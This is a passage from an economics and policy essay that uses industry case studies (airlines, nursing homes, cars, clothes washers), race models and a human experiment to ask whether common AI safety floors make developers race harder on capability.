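Buehler and Schuett, in *Certification and minimum quality standards when some consumers are uninformed*, study two firms whose quality only some customers can observe. A floor makes the products more alike, which intensifies competition and may deter new firms from entering. A certificate for products above a threshold doesn't restrict what firms can offer. If a regulator mainly worries that developers will lose a way to stand out, a certificate avoids that problem, but it also lets the least safe developer continue without improving its safety.

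### When safety changes the cost of capability

In the table's examples, safety work doesn't change the cost of capability. Birg and Voßwinkel point out that this assumption is often unrealistic. For example, energy-saving lamps used far less power than traditional bulbs, but many customers thought the light was worse. Modern dishwashers use less water but take longer. Birg and Voßwinkel suggest adding a term γ*sv* to the cost of each unit. If γ is positive, more safety makes capability more expensive, and a safety floor lowers capability. If γ is negative, both effects are reversed.

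Even a weak link can outweigh the effect in the table. If customers cannot see safety, a floor of *V* changes each firm's capability *s* by −γ*V*. With γ at 0.1 and a floor of 1, capability falls by 0.1 at each firm, to 3.15 and 1.65. This fall is twice as large as the rise that a label and a floor of 2 produce, although the link adds only about 3 percent to the leader's cost of a further unit of capability. With γ at −0.1, the same floor raises capability by 0.1 at each firm.

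Safety and capability are probably complements in some AI work and substitutes in other work. A filter that checks every answer uses computing power and sometimes blocks a legitimate request, while training on human feedback can make a model both safer and more useful. Finding out which kind of work an obligation requires may therefore help a regulator more than settling whether the two qualities are complements or substitutes in general. Developers could estimate how much an obligation would add to the cost of their next improvement in capability, although they would have a reason to exaggerate.

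Laufer and colleagues find the same pattern in their model of AI, where one company develops a general-purpose model and others adapt it for particular uses. When both types of company face a safety floor, the more it costs to improve safety and performance together, the less they invest in performance. If improving both together is cheaper than improving each separately, they improve performance and exceed the floor. Neither result involves rivalry between frontier developers, because Laufer and colleagues model only one.

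*Minimum quality standards in a horizontally differentiated market* (Maxwell, 2000) examines labels for products that can become greener only by getting worse in some other way. The labels should encourage competition over environmental quality, but that competition may never start. A well-chosen floor can then make all customers better off. For AI, this suggests that publishing safety information may not be enough to make developers compete on safety, even if customers understand it.

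The most surprising result from Laufer and colleagues is that a safety floor can reduce safety when it applies only to the company adapting the AI model. In their simplest example, safety reaches 0.5 with no rule. If the law requires 0.49 from the adapter alone, the original developer does less safety work because it knows the adapter must make up the difference, and safety falls to 0.49. Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the adapter raise final safety to 1 and leave both companies better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

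*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that floors raise investment in safety, whether they apply to the developer or to its business customers, and doesn't find the harmful effect. In its model, the companies that use the AI compete with each other, and accidents become rarer with more safety training data, following the scaling laws that machine-learning researchers have measured. Strict floors reduce profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or drive the developer out of the market. This gives some support to the view that floors slow the industry down, but the paper also models only one developer and assumes that safety work never makes the AI less useful.

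### What the models leave out

None of these models includes a catastrophe. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and studies lesser failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. In Birg and Voßwinkel's model, the harm to outsiders falls steadily as products improve, and neither firm suffers from the other's failures. An AI catastrophe could hurt every developer, so a developer would benefit if a floor made its rivals safer, though that developer might also speed up, as developers do in Gan's model.

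The models also include no large reward for having the best product. In the example with a label and no floor, the leader's product is nearly twice as good as the laggard's, yet the two firms split the customers equally and earn the same profit. If the best AI model won most of the market, second place would be much less attractive, and a 1.5 percent gain in capability might decide which firm came first. The small effect in the table is therefore a poor guide to such a market.

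The models' assumptions about costs are another difficulty. Birg and Voßwinkel assume that higher quality makes each unit more expensive, which is reasonable for better insulation in a refrigerator. A frontier developer pays for most of a model's capability once, during research and training, although a larger model also costs more to run. Birg and Voßwinkel acknowledge that if quality were purely a fixed cost and every customer still bought, the strategic effect of quality choices would disappear from their model. Ronnen and Garella use fixed costs, but their models include only one kind of quality.

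Finally, each firm in these models chooses its quality once. A rise in *s* from 3.25 to 3.30 means a slightly better product, but the models don't include when it is released. A floor could affect whether a developer releases its next AI system in March or in June without changing the system's capability.

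## What happened in industries that fixed one dimension of competition

Regulators have fixed one dimension of competition in several industries, and researchers have measured how firms responded. Some of this evidence covers behavior that the models of product quality leave out, such as when firms release new products and whether they obey the rule. The usual example of competition shifting to other dimensions is American air travel before 1978.

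### Airlines under fixed fares

From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares on flights between American states. It usually rejected discounts, and it let no new national airline into the market. But the law barred it from limiting how many flights an airline scheduled. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) describes how airlines that couldn't offer lower fares competed with more frequent flights, newer aircraft, food and entertainment. Braniff ran an advertising campaign about its flight attendants' designer uniforms.

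Frequent flights were the most expensive part of this rivalry, and Douglas and Miller explained the logic in 1974. Travellers like convenient departure times, so an airline that adds a flight gains passengers, mostly from its rivals rather than from people who would otherwise have stayed at home. The rivals then add flights too, everyone's share ends up roughly where it began, and the planes fly emptier. Falling behind was costly because the airline with most of the seats on a route attracted an even larger share of the passengers.

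A made-up example shows how the fare determines the number of empty seats. Suppose a plane with 100 seats costs $5,000 to fly, however many people are on board. The number of passengers it needs to break even is

cost of the flight / fare

A 100-seat flight that costs $5,000 to operate breaks even with about 71 passengers at a fare of $70, or 50 at $100. If the regulator sets the fare at $100, airlines keep adding flights until half the seats are empty, because each flight is profitable up to that point.

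The real figures were similar. Between 1960 and 1965, airlines flying within California, where the board had no authority over fares, filled more than 71 percent of their seats. The national airlines' occupancy on regulated routes was over 15 percentage points lower, and by the early 1970s average occupancy had fallen below 50 percent. A flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $11.43, while one from Boston to Washington, only 59 miles longer, cost at least $24.65.

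The economist Theodore Keeler estimated that airline fares in 1968 were between 20 and nearly 100 percent above the long-run cost of a competitive service, yet the airlines earned ordinary returns. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed the study in 1977 and reported that Keeler attributed this to too little competition on price and too much on service. Alfred Kahn, who later chaired the board, had made the general point in 1971 that if a rule keeps price above cost, competition "will tend to raise cost to the level of price". When the board raised fares to restore profits, the airlines added more flights and their average costs rose again.

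The board also refused to let airlines with older, slower planes charge less than airlines with new ones. This pushed airlines to adopt new aircraft sooner, which is this history's closest parallel to capability competition. An equivalent rule for AI would forbid developers from selling last year's models at a discount.

The airlines also had a safety floor. Federal regulators certified aircraft and oversaw airline operations both before and after Congress deregulated fares in 1978, and Borenstein and Rose see little evidence that the economic rules and the safety rules affected each other. After deregulation, planes gradually filled up, and by 2011 they were 83 percent full. The standard example of competition shifting to another dimension is therefore evidence about fixed prices rather than safety floors.

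### Why a quality floor works differently

In a made-up example where the regulator sets the fare at $100, a flight with 71 passengers earns $2,100 more than it costs to run. The airlines spend that margin on extra flights.

Suppose instead that airlines set their own fares and a new safety rule adds $500 to the cost of each flight. At the old fare of $70, a plane now needs 79 passengers to break even, so airlines have a reason to run fewer flights. If they raise the fare to $77 and nobody stops flying, the plane needs 71 passengers again and they can keep the same timetable. Either way, the rule hasn't given airlines any extra money to spend on attracting passengers in other ways.

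A fixed price stops firms from competing on price and leaves them a margin to spend on something else. A quality floor does neither, since firms can still undercut each other. They can also exceed the floor, whereas an airline couldn't charge more or less than the board's fare. The Smith School of Business' *The Quality Hit From Cartels and Monopolies* reports a matching pattern across industries: competition raises quality where regulators control prices firmly, but the evidence is less clear where prices are free.

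An AI safety floor is a quality floor in this sense, and the laws enacted since 2024 leave developers free to set their own prices. A floor might still create spare money in two ways. The safest firm might relax its own safety efforts, or compliance costs might keep competitors out and let the remaining firms charge more. Studies of real quality floors provide some evidence on both.

### Nursing homes and child care

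New Mexico in 2000 and Vermont in 2001 set their first minimums for total nursing time in nursing homes, at 2.5 and 3.0 hours per resident per day. Compared with 21 homes that were already at the minimum or up to 10 percent above it, homes that had been below it added 0.31 hours on average, and homes that had been more than 10 percent above it cut 0.30 hours. People who worry about uniform safety floors fear that the safest AI developer would similarly reduce its safety efforts.

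However, the cut may not be real. It stops being statistically significant once the analysis allows for separate trends in the two states. Staffing at homes with unusually many or unusually few nurses in one period also tends to move back toward the average in the next, with or without a new law. That would produce a fall and a rise of about the same size, which is what the figures show.

If the better-staffed homes did free some money, it isn't clear what they spent it on. The share of their residents who developed contractures, a stiffening of the limbs that regular stretching prevents, fell by 7.65 percentage points, and the share under physical restraint fell by 5.01 points. These homes might have begun competing on results instead of staff numbers, but the improvement in contractures had disappeared by the fourth year. Bedsores and the use of feeding tubes didn't change significantly.

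Nursing homes that had to improve looked for cheap ways to do so. In New Mexico, they employed fewer registered nurses and made up the hours with nurse aides, who need only 75 hours of training. When California and Ohio tightened their minimums, nursing time rose by 5 percent on average, but a smaller share came from qualified nurses. Some homes also saved on staff who weren't nurses. *Do Minimum Quality Standards Improve Quality?*, which covers the whole country from 1996 to 2005, finds that requiring another half hour a day from licensed nurses raised the quality of care by 25 percent. But a minimum for direct care in general had no significant effect, possibly because homes found ways around it.

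A law that measures compliance by the number of safety tests could fail in the same way if developers ran many easy tests and few difficult ones. Even easy tests take some effort, so those developers would have no extra effort to put into capability.

Nursing homes took time to comply with minimum staffing rules. When California raised its minimum, nearly three quarters of the homes that Matsudaira (2014) studied were below the new level. They added staff, but other measures of quality didn't improve. Federal law has required homes to have a registered nurse on duty for eight hours a day since 1987, and regulators were still looking for ways to enforce this in 2018. *Assessing the impact of enforcement and compliance with minimum staffing standards* describes their solution of downgrading the public star ratings of homes that fell short.

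Only 10 of 114 homes in New Mexico and Vermont closed within four years, and neither the worst-staffed nor the best-staffed homes were significantly more likely to close than the others. Five of the ten were among the eight homes attached to hospitals, which had recently suffered from a change in Medicare payments.

Child care is the clearer case of firms leaving the market. American states limit how many children each staff member may look after and set training requirements. Hotz and Xiao (2011) followed individual centres and local markets as states changed these rules. Stricter rules reduced the number of centres, especially in poorer areas, and raised quality among those that remained, especially in richer areas. A centre with fewer local competitors may be able to charge more, so a floor could leave some firms with a margin. But there is little sign that centres spend that margin on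 a race to improve. Parents choose among centres near home, and no centre can take most of the market by improving first.

### Cars

American fuel-economy standards look at first like a case of displacement. Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, used data on nearly every car and light truck model sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006. He estimated how much fuel economy a manufacturer gives up for more power or weight, and how much technology raised fuel economy each year at a given weight and power. Fuel economy rose by 15 percent, but it could have risen by nearly 60 percent if cars and trucks had kept their 1980 weight and power. Between 1980 and 2004, the average new car gained 80 percent in horsepower and 12 percent in weight.

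Manufacturers therefore put most of their technical progress into something other than the regulated quality, but they did so mainly when the standard wasn't getting stricter. In Knittel's data, the fuel-economy standard for cars rose steeply in the early 1980s and didn't rise after 1990. Technology improved by about 3.7 percent a year up to 1985 and by about 1.6 percent a year from then until 2006. Expensive petrol probably explains part of the faster early progress, and real petrol prices later fell by 30 percent, which made powerful cars cheaper to run.

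A binding fuel-economy standard also makes power harder to add. Knittel estimates that a car with 10 percent less horsepower goes 2.6 percent further on the same fuel, so a manufacturer struggling to meet the standard has a reason to limit power. Manufacturers resumed the horsepower race because the standard stopped rising, and they would probably have competed on power at least as much with no standard.

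Some competition did shift to vehicles that the car standard didn't cover. From 1980 to 2004, the fuel economy of new cars rose by 19.8 percent and that of new light trucks by 15.7 percent. The combined average rose by less than 6.5 percent because light trucks, which use more fuel, grew from about 20 percent of sales to over 51 percent. Light trucks had a separate standard, and vehicles above 8,500 pounds had none. Buyers' tastes and cheap petrol also increased truck sales, so Knittel's figures don't show how much of the shift the rules caused.

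A safety floor for AI could create a comparable risk if it covered one type of system but put lighter duties on a close substitute. A developer might then put its effort into the substitute, for example by building models just under a size threshold. The remedy would be to redraw the boundary, since this could happen however strict the floor is.

### Clothes washers

Clothes washers provide the best evidence that a quality floor can speed up an industry. The federal minimum for energy efficiency and the requirements for the voluntary Energy Star label both became stricter in 2004, 2007 and 2011. In *Do energy efficiency standards hurt consumers?*, Brucal and Roberts (2017) used monthly sales data from American retailers covering about a third of the washers shipped. They tracked each model's price from month to month to separate price from quality.

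On this measure, the price of a washer of constant quality fell by $464 between 2002 and 2011. The average price people paid hardly changed, so they were buying much better machines for about the same money. The fall was fastest around the new standards. Prices for the same models fell by 1.7 percent a month in the twelve months surrounding the 2004 change, but rose by 0.4 percent a month in the year before and 0.3 percent a month in the year after.

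New models also arrived sooner and at the same time as one another. One would normally expect manufacturers to stagger their launches so that each model is new for a while, but a stricter standard makes them all replace their less efficient models by the same date. The average age of the models on sale dropped sharply around the policy changes. In a summary of the work, Brucal and Roberts report that convenience and space-saving features improved along with energy efficiency. They suggest that a manufacturer forced to redesign a washer may find it profitable to make other improvements at the same time.

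It is less certain how much of this the standards caused. Around new standards, washer prices fell 1.2 percentage points a month more than prices for refrigerators, whose federal minimum didn't change in 2004 or later in the period. The extra gain in quality was too small to distinguish from chance. Refrigerators are an imperfect comparison because their Energy Star label changed and because manufacturers tended to launch new refrigerators and washers together. Brucal and Roberts argue that these problems make their estimates too low.

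Manufacturers launched washers faster, but Brucal and Roberts conclude in the published version that much of the fall in prices came from manufacturers undercutting their own older models, not from competition with each other. When a manufacturer's other washers were on average a month newer, it charged about $3.90 less for a given model. When its rivals' washers were a month newer, the difference was only $0.74, which could be chance.

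So this floor may have sped up progress without intensifying rivalry. It worked by making old designs illegal to manufacture. A duty to publish a safety plan does not have that effect, but a technical requirement might. If every model on sale had to resist a certain kind of attack by 1 January, and developers could meet the requirement only by training new models, several more capable models might appear in December. A regulator could reduce this risk by allowing developers to comply by repairing an existing model, such as with an added filter.

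### How far the cases carry over to frontier AI

Frontier AI has few developers, a lot of money from investors and possibly a large prize for being first. The industries with quality floors have at most some of these features:

| Industry | Few rivals | Funding beyond sales | Prize for being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines before 1978 | Yes, one or two on most routes | Some, from subsidies | Some, for new aircraft |
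| Nursing homes | Depends on the area | Little | Little |
| Child care | Depends on the area | Little | Little |
| Cars | Yes | Little | Little |
| Clothes washers | Yes | Little | Some, for new models |
| Frontier AI | Yes | A great deal | Possibly very large |

AI resembles the airlines more than nursing homes in these features. This gives some support to the claim that floors intensify capability competition, but having few firms isn't enough to produce the airlines' behaviour. Regulated planes were emptier on routes with more competitors, so the wasted capacity depended on rivalry as well as a profit margin. Washers also come from a few large manufacturers, but their prices fell when the standard rose.

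The cases of quality floors probably overstate how much a safety floor would slow AI developers, because outside funding can cover the cost of meeting it. A nursing home that has to hire nurses may save on other staff because its income is limited. A developer that can raise another billion dollars can pay for safety work without cutting its capability research.

Investors' money could play the same role as the airlines' margin, since it lets developers spend more on capability than their customers currently pay for. But developers have that money with or without a floor, so a floor adds to capability spending only if it leads investors to provide more. It would most likely do so by protecting existing developers from new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board protected existing airlines by refusing entry for forty years, and growing demand then went to those firms. A regulator worried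 about displacement should therefore check whether a floor keeps new developers out.

The other possible source of money for capability is a careful developer that cuts its safety spending. The nursing homes allow a rough estimate of how much this could free. The better-staffed homes had been about 0.9 hours above the minimum and cut 0.3 hours, or about 8 percent of their nursing time. If the hypothetical developer that spends $1 billion on safety and $9 billion on capability cut its safety spending by the same percentage, it would free $80 million. Putting all of that into capability would raise its capability spending by only 0.9 percent.

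None of the four industries with quality floors clearly shows firms shifting effort from the regulated quality to something else that attracts customers. That shift is the third of the argument's four links, and 30 percent seems a more reasonable probability for it than the original 70 percent. With the other links unchanged, the probability that all four hold for a rule that mainly requires a published framework falls from about 7 percent to about 3 percent.

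Of the features that might drive AI competition, a large prize for being first is the hardest to find in these industries. A washer manufacturer that launches a month late loses some sales, and a nursing home that improves a year late loses some residents. If being first in AI is worth far more than that, it might seem worth moving even $80 million.

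## What race models predict when every developer faces the same floor

Race models add a large prize for finishing first, which the product-quality models leave out. A few developers each decide how fast to go. Going faster improves a developer's chance of winning but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt them all.

The idea that common rules make a race less intense comes largely from a simple model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* summarises the result that each competitor may find it rational to cut its safety work to win, even though the risk of a calamity in which nobody wins is then high. Askell and colleagues followed in 2019 with an argument about collective action. Later models mostly predict a race too, but their predictions differ on how a common floor affects it.

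### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

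In a model co-created by Wioletta Dziuda, firms keep racing when there are more than a critical number of them, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda, who teaches at the UChicago Harris policy school, explained that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it might as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

In a made-up example, two developers race to build AGI, which is worth 40 to the winner if nothing goes wrong. There is a 60 percent chance of a catastrophe whoever builds it, and each developer loses 50 if one happens.

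| What a developer does | Expected prize | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races, with an even chance of winning | 8 | 30 | −22 |
| Stays out while the other builds AGI | 0 | 30 | −30 |
| Stays out, and so does the other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. Its expected loss is 30 whether or not it races, so that loss doesn't affect the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in another model, where the shared risk cancels out of each competitor's choice.

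Both developers would gain 22 from a rule that stopped them both, which is why firms in a race may want common constraints. But a safety floor lets them keep racing. Suppose it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 60 to 40 percent. Racing now has an expected value of −8 and staying out −20. Both developers are better off than before, but in this example the floor also strengthens the incentive to race. The advantage of racing over staying out grows from 8 to 12 because the winner is more likely to survive to enjoy the prize.

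Models differ on whether more competitors make a race worse. Polborn (2025), in *Competitively Irresponsible*, finds that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more makes them less reckless. The model Polborn later wrote with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda suggests that more competitors make the race worse. In Gan's model, going from three developers to two cuts the share of computing power each puts into capability research from 50 to 11 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53 percent, about as much as when all three raise their safety share from 5 to 25 percent.

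This complicates the warning from other industries about floors that keep out new competitors. Protected firms may have more money to spend on capability, but in two of these three models they also have less reason to hurry. In Polborn's model, the most reckless competitor alone determines how much risk the others can settle on, so a floor that exempts that competitor would probably achieve little.

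In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources can make the outcome safer when there are few firms, so restricting resources, for instance by limiting computing power, can raise or lower the risk. A floor that requires a lot of paperwork but adds no safety would presumably work like any other loss of resources, and could increase the risk in an industry with few firms.

### Releasing early or testing first

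*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a race over when to release, between two developers that each have a finished product that may be unsafe. Each can release now, or test first and release in a second period if the product passes. The simplest version assumes perfect tests, so a developer that tests first never releases an unsafe product.

The model has five quantities:

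- λ is the probability that a product is unsafe.
- *L* is what an unsafe product costs its developer in liability. A safe product earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself.
- δ is the weight that developers give to the second period.
- *k* is the market share that a developer with a head start keeps when its rival arrives later.
- ρ measures how closely the safety of the two products is linked, from 0 (independent) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe).

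Two formulas then determine what happens:

Es = (1 − λ) − λ*L*

Ep = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(*k* − ½)

Es is the payoff from deploying early if there were no rival and no second period. Ep is the gain from pre-empting a rival. It multiplies the extra market share, *k* − ½, by the probability that both products are safe, because a head start matters only if the rival has a product to sell later.

When Es is negative, the developers would earn most in total if both waited. If Ep is larger than the loss |Es|, each releases early whatever the other does. If Ep is less than half of |Es|, both wait. In between, each developer releases early only if it expects the other to, so there are two equilibria: both release early or both wait. The lower threshold is half the loss because developers that both release early split the market and the expected loss.

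When λ = 0.52, *L* = δ = 1 and ρ = 0.8, Es is −0.04 and the probability that both products are safe is 43 percent.

| Market share kept, *k* | Ep | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.172 | A race: both release early |
| 0.55 | 0.0215 | Two equilibria: both release early, or both wait |
| 0.52 | 0.0086 | Both wait |

In the middle row, each developer earns 0.265 if both wait and 0.245 if both release early. But a developer that waits while its rival releases early earns only 0.2435. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to a fear of missing out. If ρ falls to 0.2, the probability that both products are safe drops to 28 percent and Ep drops to 0.014. Because that is below 0.02, half the loss, the race disappears and both developers wait.

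The example is finely balanced, since early release loses only 0.04. When λ is 0.6, even a developer that keeps 90 percent of the market releases early only if it expects its rival to do the same.

### Adding a floor to this model

Choi and colleagues don't include a safety floor in their model. They conclude that direct rules based on risk, such as the EU's AI Act, may be justified where policy can't do much about head starts or the fear of missing out. The three effects of a floor described below are inferences from their formulas.

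A floor that requires testing before release blocks early deployment. In the race at *k* = 0.90, each developer's earnings rise from 0.245 to 0.265, about 8 percent, and no unsafe product reaches customers. This supports the view that common rules make a race less intense, and it gives developers a selfish reason to welcome them. A duty to publish a safety plan would not have this effect, because a developer could do so and still release early.

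A floor that makes the technology safer without controlling the release date can lead developers to release earlier. Suppose *k* is 0.52, so both developers wait, and a required training method then reduces λ from 0.52 to 0.50. Early release no longer loses money, and Ep is 0.009, so each developer now releases early whatever the other does. The chance that at least one unsafe product reaches customers rises from zero to 55 percent, even though each product is slightly safer. Raising *L* from 1 to 1.1 would make both wait again. A legislature that requires safer methods can therefore avoid this effect by also requiring tests or increasing liability.

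The third effect depends on how similar a floor makes the developers. If every developer has to use the same safety methods, their products may share blind spots, which raises ρ. At *k* = 0.55, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 makes a race possible where there was none. It also raises the chance that both products are unsafe from 32 to 47 percent, although neither is more likely to be unsafe on its own. Simultaneous failures could be much worse than separate ones if hospitals or banks rely on one system as a backup for the other. Choi and colleagues attribute the link between products to developers building on similar models, not to regulation, so the size of this effect is unknown. A floor that specifies a result and lets developers choose how to reach it should reduce the problem.

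Tests of real AI systems are far from perfect, and that changes some of these results. When tests miss a lot, releasing a product reveals something that testing can't. If the two products are closely linked, each developer may hold back and let the other find out whether such products are safe. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, because the developers would earn more in total if both released early. With *L* = δ = 1, their formulas make insufficient entry possible, and rule out most races, when

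*k* < λ / (2 − 2λ)

and λ is below about 0.73. With λ at 0.6, for example, this is the case whenever a head start secures less than 75 percent of the market. A higher ρ can then discourage early release instead of encouraging it. The developers' lost profit need not worry a regulator, though. If a catastrophe would do enough harm to society, waiting is still better overall, unless the second period counts for much more than the first.

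When tests are imperfect, *k* may partly reflect safety. Choi and colleagues point out that some of the extra market share may come from customers preferring a product they have already seen work safely, which rewards the developer that releases first. If customers trusted a test that every developer had to pass, a newcomer would look nearly as safe as an established product, *k* would fall, and developers would gain less from hurrying. This inference contradicts the four-link argument, because here a floor reduces the pressure to race by removing a safety advantage.

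### Risk compensation

Economists call it risk compensation when people drive faster because their car has better brakes. The early releases at λ = 0.50 are an extreme case, in which a small improvement in safety makes the outcome more dangerous. In Gan's model, developers choose their speed on a continuous scale, so their extra speed cancels only part of the safety improvement.

Each developer in that model accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least

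*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*N* is the number of developers, *r* is their monthly discount rate (a measure of impatience), κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the minimum is about 8.3 percent a month. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that and impatience for 0.25. The remaining 0.5 arises because each developer ignores the harm its speed does to the others.

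None of these quantities includes the amount of safety work, so a floor changes only how much a month of delay achieves, not the pressure to race. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and developers kept their old pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, this speeding up cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction. Raising the safety share to 10 percent, a milder floor than the 25 percent discussed earlier, increases the research share from 50 to 59 percent but still lowers the probability of catastrophe to 67.5 percent.

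A safety floor can speed developers up only if they were holding back on capability research without it. In Gan's model with four developers, each puts 95 percent of its computing power into capability research, the most that a 5 percent safety share allows. A floor of 25 percent would force them down to 75 percent and, by Gan's formula for arrival dates, lengthen the takeoff from about 14.6 months to 15.8. With three developers, the same floor has the opposite effect, shortening the takeoff from 18 months to 15.8.

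Gan's three developers hold computing power back from research only because they fear a catastrophe, whereas real developers also do it to serve paying customers. A developer that reserves half its chips for those customers won't move them to research just because its models have become safer. A regulator worried about risk compensation should therefore ask whether any developer has delayed a model because of the danger. Amodei's statement that Anthropic has sometimes given up part of its commercial lead for its mission suggests that at least one has.

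Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that faster progress in safety can reduce racing. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance, up to a maximum speed of 1, while safety advances at its own speed *g*. A disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety. The firms can either race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does.

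Let *h* be the hazard of disaster while capability is ahead of safety, and assume it doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Let α measure how much a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β how much its rival's capability lowers it. Racing is the only equilibrium if *h* is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), and pacing is the only equilibrium if *h* is above (1 − *g*)α. Between these thresholds, either can happen. The table uses *h* = 0.3, α = 2 and β = 1.

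| Speed of safety, *g* | Only racing if *h* is below | Only pacing if *h* is above | Result at *h* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

When safety advances almost as fast as capability can, a firm gains little by running ahead of safety. But lowering the hazard makes racing more attractive, and at *g* = 0.9, reducing *h* from 0.3 to 0.05 makes firms race again instead of keeping pace with safety. A floor that requires firms to share safety research might therefore slow the race by raising *g*, while one that requires them to contain accidents might speed it up by lowering *h*. The model doesn't show how far a legal duty could raise *g*, because neither firm in it can influence *g*.

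In this model, pacing is also harder to sustain at intermediate levels of risk if a firm can develop a new AI model in secret for long enough to build up a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models would help. Armstrong and colleagues, however, found that knowing more about one's position in the race could increase the danger. The results differ at least partly because Armstrong's competitors choose once and can't react to each other, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down when they see their rival doing so. A floor that requires developers to report internal capabilities is therefore more likely to help if the reports are frequent and reach rivals early enough for them to change their plans.

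None of these models lets a developer win customers by having a stricter safety policy than its rival. They can't test the first three links of the four-link argument, so the estimate for the whole argument remains about 3 percent.

### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race where each participant played a company developing a technology. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

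In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff: 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100, and tied players split it. But a player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe could lose everything. That risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

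A race lasted nine rounds on average. Two players who always chose Safe would each have an expected payoff of about 59. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, two who always chose Unsafe would each have an expected payoff of about 7, but participants facing that risk still chose Unsafe often.

Both preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. A player's general willingness to gamble also did not predict Unsafe choices.

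The clearest pattern in the later, exploratory analysis was that players copied each other. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. In a more detailed analysis, the ratio was 1.8 for players who had themselves just chosen Safe.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that falling behind leads people to take risks.

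Players in the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent chose Unsafe more often than those in the 60 and 90 percent groups, by 0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations. (A figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the regression coefficients and the discussion both match the direction reported here.) People took more risks when the risks were smaller, as risk compensation predicts. However, the researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the earlier results, and both differences were barely significant, with *p* at about 0.049.

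No group in the experiment faced a safety floor, and the rules made the Unsafe option faster and better paid from the start. Players' copying of each other's Unsafe choices still somewhat supports the view that floors calm a race, because a rule that stopped one player from choosing Unsafe would leave the other with no Unsafe choice to copy. But strangers playing about nine rounds online may not behave like companies, which have months to decide and lawyers to consult.

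### Do the models assume their conclusion?

Critics can object that race models assume safety and speed draw on the same resources, so the result that racing reduces safety follows from the assumption. *Information Hazards in AI Races* states explicitly that each competitor has to divide its resources between a technology's performance and its safety. The objection applies to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, which starts from that division.

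However, developers can race even when safety and capability don't share a budget. Choi and colleagues leave safety spending out of their model and name it as a topic for future research. The race in their model comes from the timing of releases, not from spending. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, yet the firms still race when the hazard is low.

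A floor's effect on capability research depends more on where the resources for safety come from. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, resources that a floor reserved for safety would have to come from those devoted to speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes that a safety floor moves computing power from customers to safety, so capability research stays the same. Gan's model also takes the computing power from customers but lets developers change their plans in response, and with three developers, capability research increases. The same floor can therefore lower capability research, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on what developers give up to comply and whether they then change their plans.

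Some safety work also improves the product, so it has no separate budget. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on quality, so strong competition should produce a good deal of safety against many types of accident. The exception is research into rare catastrophes, which the paper finds frontier developers neglect. The assumption that safety and capability compete for a shared budget is therefore most realistic for the work that floors on frontier AI are meant to require. If a developer assigns ten researchers to study how a model might escape human control, they can't also work on making the next model more capable, and no customer will pay extra for what they find.

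## Sorting legal duties by what they cost a developer

Current legal safety floors require developers to give up little, and much of what they require costs the same regardless of how fast a developer works.

### What the laws require

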